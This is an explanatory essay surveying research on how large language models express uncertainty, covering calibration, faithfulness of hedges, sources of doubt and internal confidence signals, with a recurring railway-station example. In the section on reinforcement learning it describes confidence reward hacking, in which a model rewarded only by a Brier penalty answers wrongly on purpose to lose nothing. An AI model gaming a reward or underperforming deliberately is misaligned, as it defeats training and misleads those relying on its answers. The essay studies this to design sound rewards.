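# Whether large language models can say accurately how sure they are, and why it matters in public health, programming and education

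## What counts as an accurate statement of uncertainty

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to reply to what people type. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models, and people consult them about medicines, homework and software. Some of the replies are false, and readers often cannot check them, so they need the wording of a reply to show how far to rely on it. Researchers call the study of this problem uncertainty quantification. They judge statements of uncertainty by several standards, and a reply can meet one and fail another.

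Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, what year a small railway station opened. Six replies give 1912, two give 1913, one gives 1908 and one gives 1921. The most common answer, 1912, may or may not be correct. An ordinary user asks only once. If the reply is "It was 1912", the user cannot tell that four attempts in ten gave a different year. "I think 1912, but I am not sure" gives the same year with a warning that fits the four conflicting replies.

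### Why repeated answers differ

A model writes in small pieces, or tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, adds it to the text, and the computation starts again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of the field, write as

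$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})$$

where x is the question, y^t the token at position t, and y^{<t} all the tokens before it. Suppose the text has got as far as "It opened in". The model might give 1912 a probability of 0.6 (treating a year as one token, for simplicity) and spread the remaining 0.4 over other years.

The reply the user sees then depends on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would print 1912 ten times out of ten. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it occasionally produces 1913 or 1908. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Ten identical replies under greedy decoding therefore don't show how sure the model is of the answer, while ten sampled replies give some indication, but only for the temperature the evaluator used.

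This is the usual way to estimate intrinsic confidence, meaning how firmly a model holds an answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define it for a claim A as

$$\mathrm{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

k is the number of repeated answers, A_i is the claim in the i-th answer, and the bracket equals 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6 for 1912 and 0.1 for 1908, which nine of the ten replies contradict. Confidence in this sense belongs to a particular claim, so the same model can have high confidence in one answer to a question and very low confidence in another.

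Yona and colleagues took one greedy answer from a model, drew 20 more by sampling, and had a second model judge which of the 20 contradicted the first. They looked for contradictions rather than differences because models often give the same answer in more or less detail. "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" are both compatible answers to where Barack Obama was born, and "in the spring of 1912" would support an original answer of "1912". On 100 examples that they also labelled by hand, the scores based on the second model's judgements and those based on the hand labels had a correlation of 0.97.

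The estimate is still rough. If the true share of agreement is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15 with ten draws and 0.11 with twenty, so a single estimate of 0.6 hardly distinguishes a true share of 0.5 from one of 0.7. Evasive replies also distort the count, because Yona and colleagues instruct the judge not to treat a reply that avoids the question as a contradiction. Had the four conflicting replies in the station example all been "I don't know", the formula would have returned a confidence of 1.0 in the answer 1912. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, note that some techniques of this family multiply the cost of a reply by 2 to 20 or more, and that counting agreement makes little sense for a request such as "Tell me a joke", where a good model should vary its replies.

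### Putting a number on the wording

The other quantity is on the page. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks doubt, such as "probably" or "I am not sure", and some earlier work recorded only whether a sentence contained one. That puts "I'm almost sure" in the same class as "I have no idea". Yona and colleagues therefore score decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, as the probability that a reader would give to the claim on the strength of the wording alone:

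$$\mathrm{dec}(A; R, Q) = \Pr[A \text{ is true} \mid R, Q]$$

with R for the reply and Q for the question. In practice a judge model does the reading, with a few scored examples as a guide. A sentence that opens with "I think" gets 0.8 in their instructions, and a reply that offers two alternatives gets 0.5 for each. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.884 between such a judge and human ratings on short answers, which is good enough for averages over many replies, though people do differ in what they take "likely" to mean. On this scale "It was 1912" stands at or near 1.0. For "I think 1912, but I am not sure", 0.5 is a reasonable value to assume.

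A model can also attach verbalized confidence to its answer, as in "1912 (confidence: 60%)" or "1912, medium confidence". A percentage needs less interpretation than a hedge inside the sentence, but people rarely give percentages when they talk.

A reply such as "I don't know" contains no claim about the station, so neither decisiveness nor intrinsic confidence is defined for it, and Yona and colleagues leave such replies out of their scores. Detecting a model that refuses too often therefore requires another measure. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) ask evaluators to track accuracy over all questions as well as over attempted questions, since a model that declines every question makes no errors but is useless.

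### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of all the answers that a model gives at 60%, 60% should be correct. Nobody can check this on one reply, because "60%" is compatible with the station having opened in 1912 and with its having opened in some other year. It takes many questions, and the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts n answers into bins B_1 to B_M by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the size of its bin:

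$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the stated probability p_i and the outcome c_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. A confidence of 60% in the answer 1912 adds 0.16 to the sum if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong.

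Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

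Three invented models show how much these measures can differ. Each answers the same ten questions, including the one about the station, and gets six right. The first states 60% confidence in every answer. The second states 80% for five answers, four of them right, and 40% for the other five, two of them right. The third states 99% for each right answer and 85% for each wrong one. The scores below use a separate bin for each stated value.

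| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% or 40% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% or 85% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The model that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages don't help a user decide which of the ten answers to look up. Yona and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both use a constant score like this to warn that a low ECE doesn't show that a model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. The Brier score differs between the two calibrated models, but it combines calibration and discrimination into one figure.

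The model that always states either 99% or 85% has the opposite defect. Its 85% answers are all wrong, so a user who took that figure at face value would be misled every time, but anyone who knew the pattern could separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. This fault is comparatively easy to repair. An engineer can use past answers to fit a rule that maps 85% to something near zero, and Yang and colleagues list several standard methods for adjusting scores after training. Remapping can't help the model that always states 60%, because every answer would still get the same number.

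When a model's confidence discriminates poorly between its right and wrong answers, withholding the least confident answers to reduce errors also removes many correct ones. In a 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers with an error rate of 25%, near-perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. Bringing errors down to 5% in this way meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. This tradeoff arises because the confidence distributions for right and wrong answers overlap, so it would apply to a weather forecaster too.

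All of these scores require a rule for deciding which answers are right. Liang and colleagues point out that papers often leave this rule unstated. If the reference answer is "1912", a strict match would mark "in the spring of 1912" as an error, while a comparison of meanings would accept it, so the same model would get two different calibration errors.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness drops the comparison with the world. It asks whether the decisiveness of a reply matches the model's intrinsic confidence in what the reply claims. Yona and colleagues define it as one minus the mean gap between the two, over all the claims in the reply:

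$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(R; Q) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(R)|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}(R)} \bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A; R, Q) - \mathrm{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

where 𝒜(R) is the set of claims in reply R. The station replies contain one claim each, with an intrinsic confidence of 0.6:

- "It was 1912": 1 − |1.0 − 0.6| = 0.6
- "I think 1912, but I am not sure": 1 − |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.9

Too much hedging lowers the score, as does too little. "I have no idea, perhaps 1912", with a decisiveness of 0.1, would score 0.5, which is worse than the flat assertion. The score for a longer reply is the average over its claims. If all ten replies had placed the station on the coast, then "It is on the coast, and I think it opened in 1912" would have a gap of 0 for the location. The gap for the date would be 0.2, because "I think" has a decisiveness of 0.8 and the model's confidence is 0.6. The average gap would be 0.1,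 giving a faithfulness of 0.9.

Under a plain average, a model that never hedges scores exactly its own mean confidence. If it is confident in most answers, it looks faithful even though its wording never reflects how confident it is. To compare models, Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence and give every band equal weight. On this measure, called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), a model that is always fully decisive scores 0.5.

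*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes 0.5 more broadly, as the score of any model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence. But the formula can give such a model a higher score. If a model words every answer at a decisiveness of 0.5 and its confidence is evenly spread, its average gap is 0.25 and its score is 0.75, even though its wording carries no information about its confidence. So a cMFG somewhat above 0.5 could come from hedges that follow the model's confidence or from hedges unrelated to it, and an evaluator needs the correlation between decisiveness and confidence to tell which.

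### Where the standards part

Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 test uncertainty scores against correctness and only six test them against faithfulness. The argument for faithfulness starts from examples where its results differ from those of the other standards.

Suppose the station opened in 1921 and the model answers 1912 ten times out of ten, perhaps because a popular website has the date wrong. "It was 1912" then has the highest possible faithfulness, 1.0, but it is false. Scored as a statement made with 100% confidence, it adds the maximum of 1 to the Brier sum. Repeated sampling cannot detect this error because the replies never disagree. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge will remove them. They also propose using "hallucination" only for errors stated without appropriate qualification,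 so a wrong "I think 1912, but I am not sure" would no longer count as one.

The always-60% model can also understate its confidence. If it would repeat one of its ten answers every time it was asked the same question, its intrinsic confidence in that answer is 1, so "60%" is too low by 0.4. The faithfulness of that reply is only 0.6, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

Yona and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a standard that a false claim can meet. First, calibration is useful on particular questions only if the model can tell its true claims from its false ones, and models are bad at this in the cases where users most need a warning. A model that cannot tell them apart can stay calibrated only by hedging every answer alike. Intrinsic confidence, by contrast, is in principle always available inside the model. Second, calibration can conflict with honesty. If a model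 has absorbed a false belief from conspiracy channels and holds it firmly, it might have to write "I think so, but I'm really not sure" to be calibrated, which would misreport its own state.

The first of these reasons seems the stronger, but it has a gap. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader gives to the claim being true, whereas intrinsic confidence measures whether the model agrees with itself. Matching the two helps a reader who cares about railway history only to the extent that self-agreement corresponds to truth. If claims with an intrinsic confidence of 0.6 are right about 60% of the time, faithful wording is also calibrated, and the two standards don't conflict. If they are right 30% of the time, a perfectly faithful hedge still leaves the reader twice as confident as the facts allow. The 2026 paper responds by proposing a narrower sense of "I am confident", in which it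 means that the model would likely give the same answer if asked again. That meaning is clear, and an evaluator can test it without knowing when the station opened. But most people don't mean this by the words, and the paper acknowledges that its proposal depends on users who can interpret such statements appropriately.

### Sources of doubt

A single number has a further limit, which is that the same six-to-four split can arise for quite different reasons.

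The model may lack the fact because few texts mention the station, and its training data left only a faint preference for 1912. An accurate answer would then be "I think it was 1912, but I am not sure." This attributes the doubt to the model's limited information and implies that a better source would settle the date, so the user knows to look for one.

The question may also be ambiguous. Perhaps goods trains used the station from 1908 and passenger trains from 1912, and some replies used "opened" in one sense and some in the other. "I am not sure" would mislead here, because only the user's meaning is unclear. A good reply can give both dates without hedging: "If you mean passenger services, 1912; goods traffic began in 1908." Or the model can ask which sense the user means.

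Uncertainty can also come from the evidence itself. Yang and colleagues count conflicting and outdated information in the training data among its sources. If the company's records give 1912 and the local newspaper gives 1913, an accurate reply gives both dates and makes clear that the sources conflict. Saying "I am uncertain" would suggest that somebody else knows the answer. Yona and colleagues cite psychological evidence that the choice between "I am uncertain" and "It is uncertain" affects how people perceive the uncertainty.

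Repeated sampling is a poor measure of uncertainty when the evidence is unsettled. If one side of a dispute dominates the training text, the model may give that side's answer ten times out of ten and look certain. If the model has learned that the answer is disputed, it may write "The sources conflict" ten times out of ten. Its intrinsic confidence in that claim is then 1.0, so a faithful answer states the conflict firmly. Outdated information can also look certain. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model with training data from before 2023 may firmly name Paris Saint-Germain as Lionel Messi's club. Such an answer should include the date of the information it relies on.

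The technical literature divides these cases into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, as with the toss of a fair coin, where no further study improves on 50%. The 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues swaps the two terms relative to most authors, and Liang and colleagues stress that the boundary between them depends on the setting. For instance, the ambiguity about the station disappears once the user adds the word "passenger". Conflicting records fit neither term well, because a newly found document might settle the date but rereading the existing ones will not.

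To choose the right words, a model therefore needs some indication of why its answers vary as well as how much. Yona and colleagues (2026) list this as an open problem, which they call confidence attribution. Yang and colleagues describe a partial method, which is to generate clarified versions of the question and put each one to the model separately. If all the replies about passenger services give 1912 and all the replies about goods traffic give 1908, the ambiguity explains the split. If the replies about passenger services still give several different years, the remaining doubt most likely comes from a lack of knowledge.

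## Five answers to whether models can do it

Researchers who agree on these definitions still disagree about whether a language model can meet them and which ones it should have to meet. They give five answers: that models can learn to state their chance of being right, that models should instead report how firmly they hold an answer, that confidence is better measured from outside the model, that readers are the weak point, and that stated doubt is second best. These answers overlap, and some authors hold parts of several.

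### Models can learn to state their chance of being right

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) give the most hopeful answer in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They argued that a model already has information about how likely its answers are to be right, and that further training can teach it to report this in ordinary language.

They argue in part that token probabilities can measure uncertainty about phrasing rather than about the claim. A model might word the same answer as "It opened in 1912", "The opening year was 1912" or just "1912", and each wording could have a low probability even if the model gives the same date every time. Stated confidence is about the claim itself, as when a person calls a vaccine likely to work, and a user with no technical access can ask for it on any scale.

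The rest of the case concerns honesty. Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally and does not misrepresent any of it. They acknowledge that a model could be well calibrated merely by copying a well-calibrated person, but reply that a person's doubts would not match the model's own strengths and weaknesses. GPT-3, the OpenAI model they worked with, beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at multiplying three small numbers. A model that stays calibrated over many kinds of question is therefore probably reporting its own uncertainty. This argument is weaker against the possibility that a model has learned which types of question it tends to fail but cannot assess the particular answer, although Lin and colleagues did rule out some shortcuts of that kind, such as relying on the size of the numbers in a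 sum.

Later work in this line uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty:

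$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The first term is largest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right, and the second is zero only when its stated confidence equals the true chance that the answer is right. The reward therefore favours both correct answers and accurately stated confidence. If "1912" has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward for that answer is 0.36 when the model states 60% confidence and 0.20 when it states 100%.

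If the reward consists only of the Brier penalty, the model does best by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer given with 60% confidence that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 on average, while an obviously wrong year given with 0% confidence loses nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and derive the conditions a reward must meet to prevent it. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

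These proofs show what a reward encourages, but not whether the model has any information about which of its answers are likely to be right. A model without that information would earn the most reward by stating its average accuracy every time, like the always-60% model. The proofs also cover only numbers, and a model that can write "60%" hasn't necessarily learned when to write "probably".

### Models can report how firmly they hold an answer

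Yona and colleagues (2026) grant that models can produce calibrated scores. They conjecture that models cannot cleanly separate their true answers from their false ones, and that developers should therefore pursue a different goal.

The paper's argument starts with a model that has 60% confidence in each of a hundred answers, 60 of which are right. If the model asserts them all, it states 40 falsehoods as fact, but if it declines to answer, it withholds 60 correct answers, a loss the paper calls a utility tax. Developers mostly won't accept that loss, so models keep answering and keep making confident errors. The paper proposes that the model instead give all hundred answers in words that convey 60% confidence. Readers then get the 60 correct answers, and the 40 wrong ones are presented as hypotheses to check. The paper compares this to a doctor whose patients trust her because she distinguishes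 a firm diagnosis from one she is still testing.

If "hallucination" is reserved for confident errors, as proposed, none of the 40 wrong answers counts as one, provided the model hedges them appropriately. In ordinary usage all 40 are hallucinations, however the model words them. Yona and colleagues think models could in principle hedge faithfully, because this, unlike avoiding every error, does not require complete knowledge of the world.

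The redefinition separates ignorance, which more knowledge would remedy, from overconfident wording, which needs better phrasing. But when a model is confident of a false date and states it without hedging, the paper still calls the result a hallucination, "albeit a faithful one", so faithfulness alone could not end hallucination even in the narrower sense. The new definition is also harder to apply. To decide whether a wrong "I think it was 1912" counts, an evaluator has to question the model repeatedly, whereas under the old definition the evaluator needed only the right date. Under the new definition, the hallucination rate can also fall while the number of false statements stays the same, so it means little without the plain error rate.

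### Hedges are imitation, so confidence should be measured from outside

A more sceptical answer combines points from several authors, none of whom holds all of it. Models learned "I think" and "probably" from human text, but people don't use such phrases only to express doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites linguistics research showing that people also hedge to be polite to a superior or to avoid blame, and sound certain in order to persuade. The paper also shows that the frequency of these phrases differs between newspapers, books and scientific papers. A "perhaps" in a model's reply might therefore reflect the kind of text it is producing and have little to do with doubt.

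*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) draws the corresponding distinction between performed hesitancy and the genuine marking of doubt, and proposes that when rhetoric does not match its grounds, the mismatch can be measured in the text. Even Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, without detecting anything about its own state.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests whether a model uses hedges consistently, even if it uses them differently from people. For example, "perhaps" might regularly accompany high confidence, and readers could learn this if it stayed the same. The paper concludes that the meanings of hedges are fairly steady within one kind of task but drift between kinds, and that models barely distinguish one hedge from another. Some sceptics would say that a model's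 hedges have no stable meaning, but that goes too far. The paper argues for making hedges steadier and closer to human use, and does not suggest giving them up.

If what a model says about its confidence is unreliable, software could measure that confidence from its answers instead. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) comes closest to this. It describes training a model so that its right answers agree with one another and its wrong ones differ, then measuring confidence by how much the meanings of several answers vary. In the railway station example, a program might display "six of ten attempts agreed" beside the date. The figure would mean the same thing on every topic, which no hedge currently does. However, someone has to pay for the repeated answers, and the user still has to understand how much weight to give agreement between attempts.

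Measuring a model's confidence from outside assumes that the model has some. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine whether models have credences, the philosophers' term for mental states that correspond to degrees of confidence in a proposition. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models mean it literally, that models plausibly have credences although the evidence is inconclusive, and that current methods might fail to detect credences even if models have them.

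Keeling and Street argue that "The model is 60% confident" is meant literally, and isn't just shorthand for a useful number that engineers have extracted. They say researchers' own interest in honesty rules out the shorthand reading. Among other evidence, they cite Lin and colleagues' worry that a model might copy a calibrated person, which makes sense only if the model has a state of its own that the copy could misrepresent.

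They set aside models' reports about themselves when considering whether models have credences, or degrees of belief. These reports are weak evidence because a system trained to reproduce human language could produce them without having any such states. A better argument would be that credences best explain something models can do, such as navigating a simulated space from text commands, but statistical patterns in language might explain that too. They give more weight to probes, small separate networks that examine a model's internal activity and predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. Something inside the model evidently carries information about truth, but it might not be a belief. In principle, a desire would leave the same trace if its strength happened to correlate with the truth. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees.

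Their doubts about measurement apply to every common method:

- A stated confidence is one random draw among several that the model could have produced.
- The spread of repeated answers depends on temperature and on the sampling method, which the user sets, whereas a belief would belong to the model. Keeling and Street think this can be met by using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the full list of tokens. They still find no account of why the frequency of an answer should track confidence in it.
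- Token probabilities attach to words, while credences attach to propositions. Asked whether the station opened in 1912, a model spreads probability over "Yes", "sure", "probably" and "unsure". Adding up the synonyms of "Yes" is easy enough, but nobody has an obvious way to combine a 70% chance of writing "Yes" with a 12% chance of writing "probably". Rewording the question changes the figures as well.

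These objections also apply to repeated sampling, so they are as much a problem for Yona and colleagues and the advocates of outside measurement as for anyone who trusts hedges. How much they matter depends on the purpose. A reader who wants to know which dates to look up needs a score that tends to be higher for right answers, and such a score can be useful even if it does not reflect a belief. Claims about honesty are more vulnerable, because a model can be honest about its confidence only if it has some internal state to report. Yona and colleagues largely avoid this problem by reading "I am confident" as a prediction that the model would give the same answer again, which can be tested. But they then need to specify the settings under which the question is asked again, and it is harder to describe the result as candour about what the model believes.

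### Readers are the weak point

Even if a model has a good signal of how sure it is and its wording matches that signal, Ulmer and colleagues give reasons to expect that readers will misjudge the reply. In conversation, people protect themselves against false information by judging how reliable the speaker is and how plausible the claim sounds, a habit that psychologists call epistemic vigilance. Chatbots weaken both defences, because users cannot inspect the reasoning or any intention behind an answer and often ask because they lack the knowledge to judge its plausibility. An agreeable tone may make users even less vigilant. In support, Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and others in which people struggled to identify wrong answers.

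Using numbers instead of words doesn't remove the difficulty. "65%" looks like the result of a calculation, but speakers commonly round to multiples of five, and a model may have no sound basis for the figure. Some readers are uncomfortable with percentages. Two people may also understand a warning the same way but act on it differently because one tolerates more risk.

Ulmer and colleagues place only part of the blame on the reader. They trace much of the problem to training data, to the tuning of models on human preferences, and to the way a model's expressions change with the conversational role it has been given. Their remedy, which they call anthropomimetic uncertainty, is for models to imitate the way people communicate doubt by using terms consistently, adapting to the listener, and explaining why they are unsure. This seems to conflict with the complaint that models' hedges are already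 imitation. The two can be reconciled if models copy the consistency of an individual speaker, who tends to use "probably" in much the same way from one day to the next, and stop reproducing the habits of whatever text surrounds the phrase.

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, note that earlier research found broad agreement across a population on the probabilities that expressions such as "unlikely" convey. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer choosing phrases for a million users, but two individuals can still differ widely, and one patient may take "unlikely" to mean something the developer did not intend.

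### Stated doubt is second best

Even a user who understands a warning perfectly is left with a date that may be wrong. The last answer is that developers should spend their effort on getting the date right, by putting more facts into the model, letting it search, having it run a check, or having it decline. Yona and colleagues present the case for searching in order to respond to it, and connect it with agents, systems in which a model uses tools such as search engines and chooses its own steps. They ask, on the sceptic's behalf, why a model that can in principle look up any fact should know what it doesn't know.

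The case for having the software check its answers is strong. When a model only hedges, the user has to do the checking, and may be slower and worse at it than the software. Unlike a report of confidence, which is evidence about the model, a search of the railway company's records or a test run of a program gives evidence about the answer itself.

Yona and colleagues reply that tools make awareness of uncertainty more necessary. A model has to decide when to search and how to weigh the results against its existing knowledge, and they call confidence the control layer for both decisions. Their point about when to search is weaker. Searching every time is wasteful, but the waste may be acceptable when the question is about the dose of a medicine. A model that searches only when unsure will also skip the search on the errors it is most confident about, such as a date it gets wrong ten times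 out of ten. Their point about weighing results is harder to dismiss. If the search turns up both 1912 and 1913, the system still has to judge the sources and tell the user about the conflict, which means it still has to express uncertainty.

To decide when to abstain, a model has to estimate its chance of being right. Tan and colleagues describe a scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. A wrong answer therefore loses 1 point when the threshold t is 0.5 and 3 points when t is 0.75. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average in the first case and −0.6 in the second, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages a scaled form of this reward over all thresholds,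 which produces a rule that rewards accurate stated confidence. A user who reads "60%" can decide whether that is high enough, whereas a user who reads "I don't know" has to accept the developer's threshold. Abstention does have one practical advantage, since users who might overlook a hedge can't act on an answer they never received.

### Three objections to faithfulness as the goal

Yona and colleagues consider further objections to their own proposal, and their replies vary in strength.

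A critic might say that work on expressing doubt diverts effort from making models more knowledgeable. Its proponents reply that the two aims complement each other, and that developers already have strong incentives to improve accuracy, with plenty of room for improvement in newer areas such as combining text with images. A knowledgeable model that also knows its limits is better than one with either quality alone, but that doesn't settle how a laboratory should divide a fixed budget. Under the redefinition, a developer can also lower its model's hallucination rate by changing only how the answers are worded.

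Users may also prefer confident answers, which is partly why models tuned on human ratings sound so decisive. The reply is that the proposal leaves creative work aside, and that a hedge can be attached to a single date or line of code. This addresses clutter, but a person who asks a factual question may still rate "It was 1912" above "I think 1912, but I am not sure". Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that the reward models that stand in for human raters during training already score hedged statements lower. Yona and colleagues concede that users' expectations will have to change, but do not explain how that would happen.

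The strongest technical objection is that models do represent truth internally and researchers just need better probes to extract it. Yona and colleagues welcome the search, but think it assumes a single representation of truth that covers every obscure fact, and they doubt that one exists. Signals of self-agreement, by contrast, are available now. This is a persuasive reason to try those signals first, but a less persuasive argument against a more modest probe, since one that caught only errors about drug doses would still be worth having. Their argument also rests on a limit that they "conjecture" and have not shown.

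### Where the positions really part

Much of this dispute is about emphasis, but four disagreements would survive any amount of goodwill.

One question is whether models have the internal signal that each claim requires. The claims of Lin and colleagues and of Damani and colleagues require a signal that tracks whether each answer is correct. The claim of Yona and colleagues requires only a signal that tracks how consistently the model gives the same answer, provided that this consistency is useful to a reader. Evidence that a model's internal confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, on topics it was not trained to judge, would support the first, more ambitious claim.

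Even if a model had a good internal signal of its confidence, it would still be unclear whether training could make its words match that signal. Those who propose such training expect it to work. Sceptics expect the model to learn a style of hedging that is accurate on familiar questions but fails on others. The two views can be tested by checking whether the model's hedges change when its confidence changes but the subject and phrasing stay the same.

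An accurate hedge is useful if people who see it make better decisions than people who see only the answer, including when the answer is correct. This is a separate question from whether models can hedge accurately, and better models would not settle it.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the setting offers a better check than the model's stated doubt. A programmer can often run the code within seconds. A student learning the material may have no independent way to spot an error, and someone with a worrying symptom cannot safely test the advice by following it.

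## Whether models carry a signal of their own uncertainty

A model can report its uncertainty accurately only if something inside it varies with that uncertainty. Researchers look for this signal at several points between the question and the reply. Liang and colleagues rank these points by how much information they carry. Internal activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer, carry the most. The model turns its final activations into token probabilities, and evaluators then group sampled answers by meaning. Each step can lose information.

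### Four ways to read it

The cheapest method uses the token probabilities that the model computes anyway. It works best on multiple-choice questions, where a single token such as "2" is the whole answer and its probability can serve as the confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, took this approach with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on factual questions with four options. The raw probabilities were far too extreme. To correct them, the researchers divided the model's scores for the options, z, by a constant τ before converting them to probabilities:

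$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

They chose τ on 1,000 separate questions to minimise the calibration error, and the best value was 4.1. With two options, this value turns a probability of 98% into about 72%. The corrected confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90.

Open questions are harder because the probability is spread over many wordings of the same answer. A method that goes back to work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 avoids this by showing the model the question again with its own proposed answer, such as "1912", and asking whether the answer is true or false. The software then records the probability of the token for "true", so only one token has to be measured, however the model worded its original answer.

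Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect hallucinations, works with several sampled answers. The software groups them by meaning, usually by putting two answers together if each implies the other, and then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose the ten replies about the railway station all have different wordings. Treated as strings of text, they have an entropy of 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten replies. Grouped by year, they have shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to

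$$0.44 + 0.46 + 0.33 + 0.33 \approx 1.57 \text{ bits}$$

If all ten replies gave 1912, the entropy would be 0 bits. Entropy also distinguishes cases that a simple count of agreement does not. If all four dissenting replies had given 1913, the confidence in 1912 would still be 0.6, but the entropy would be only 0.97 bits. Entropy also depends on how the answers are grouped. "In the spring of 1912" implies "in 1912", but not the reverse, so a strict rule that requires each answer to imply the other would put these compatible answers in separate groups and overstate the uncertainty.

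A probe reads the activations directly. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, recorded a model's activations at the last token of each question, before it had written any answer. They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether the answer would be right:

$$\Pr[\text{right}] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Training the probe requires thousands of questions with known answers, but running it takes almost no computation. The probe can also detect uncertainty that doesn't show in the replies. Liang and colleagues give an example from mathematics. A small model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so the semantic entropy was low, but its activations lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

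### Evidence that the signal exists

Some of the clearest evidence comes from models that nobody had trained to assess themselves. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model from scratch on Classical Chinese texts. They tested it on 92 descriptions of real historical events, 92 of invented events, and 92 that added a fictional act to a real event. In one of the last group, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he really did, and presents the art of flying. The researchers measured perplexity, which is

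$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y^t \mid y^{<t})\Bigr)$$

and is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. Average perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones. Complete descriptions of the real events almost never appeared in the training data, so memorised sentences cannot explain the difference. Real events also had lower perplexity than invented ones in five of the seven English and Japanese models that Chen and colleagues tested, with the two smallest Japanese models as the exceptions.

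However, the groups' scores overlapped considerably. If the scores followed bell curves, which they do only roughly, the reported difference between real and invented events would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.77. Perplexity here also measures how well the model predicts text that the researchers supplied, which is quite different from its confidence in its own answer.

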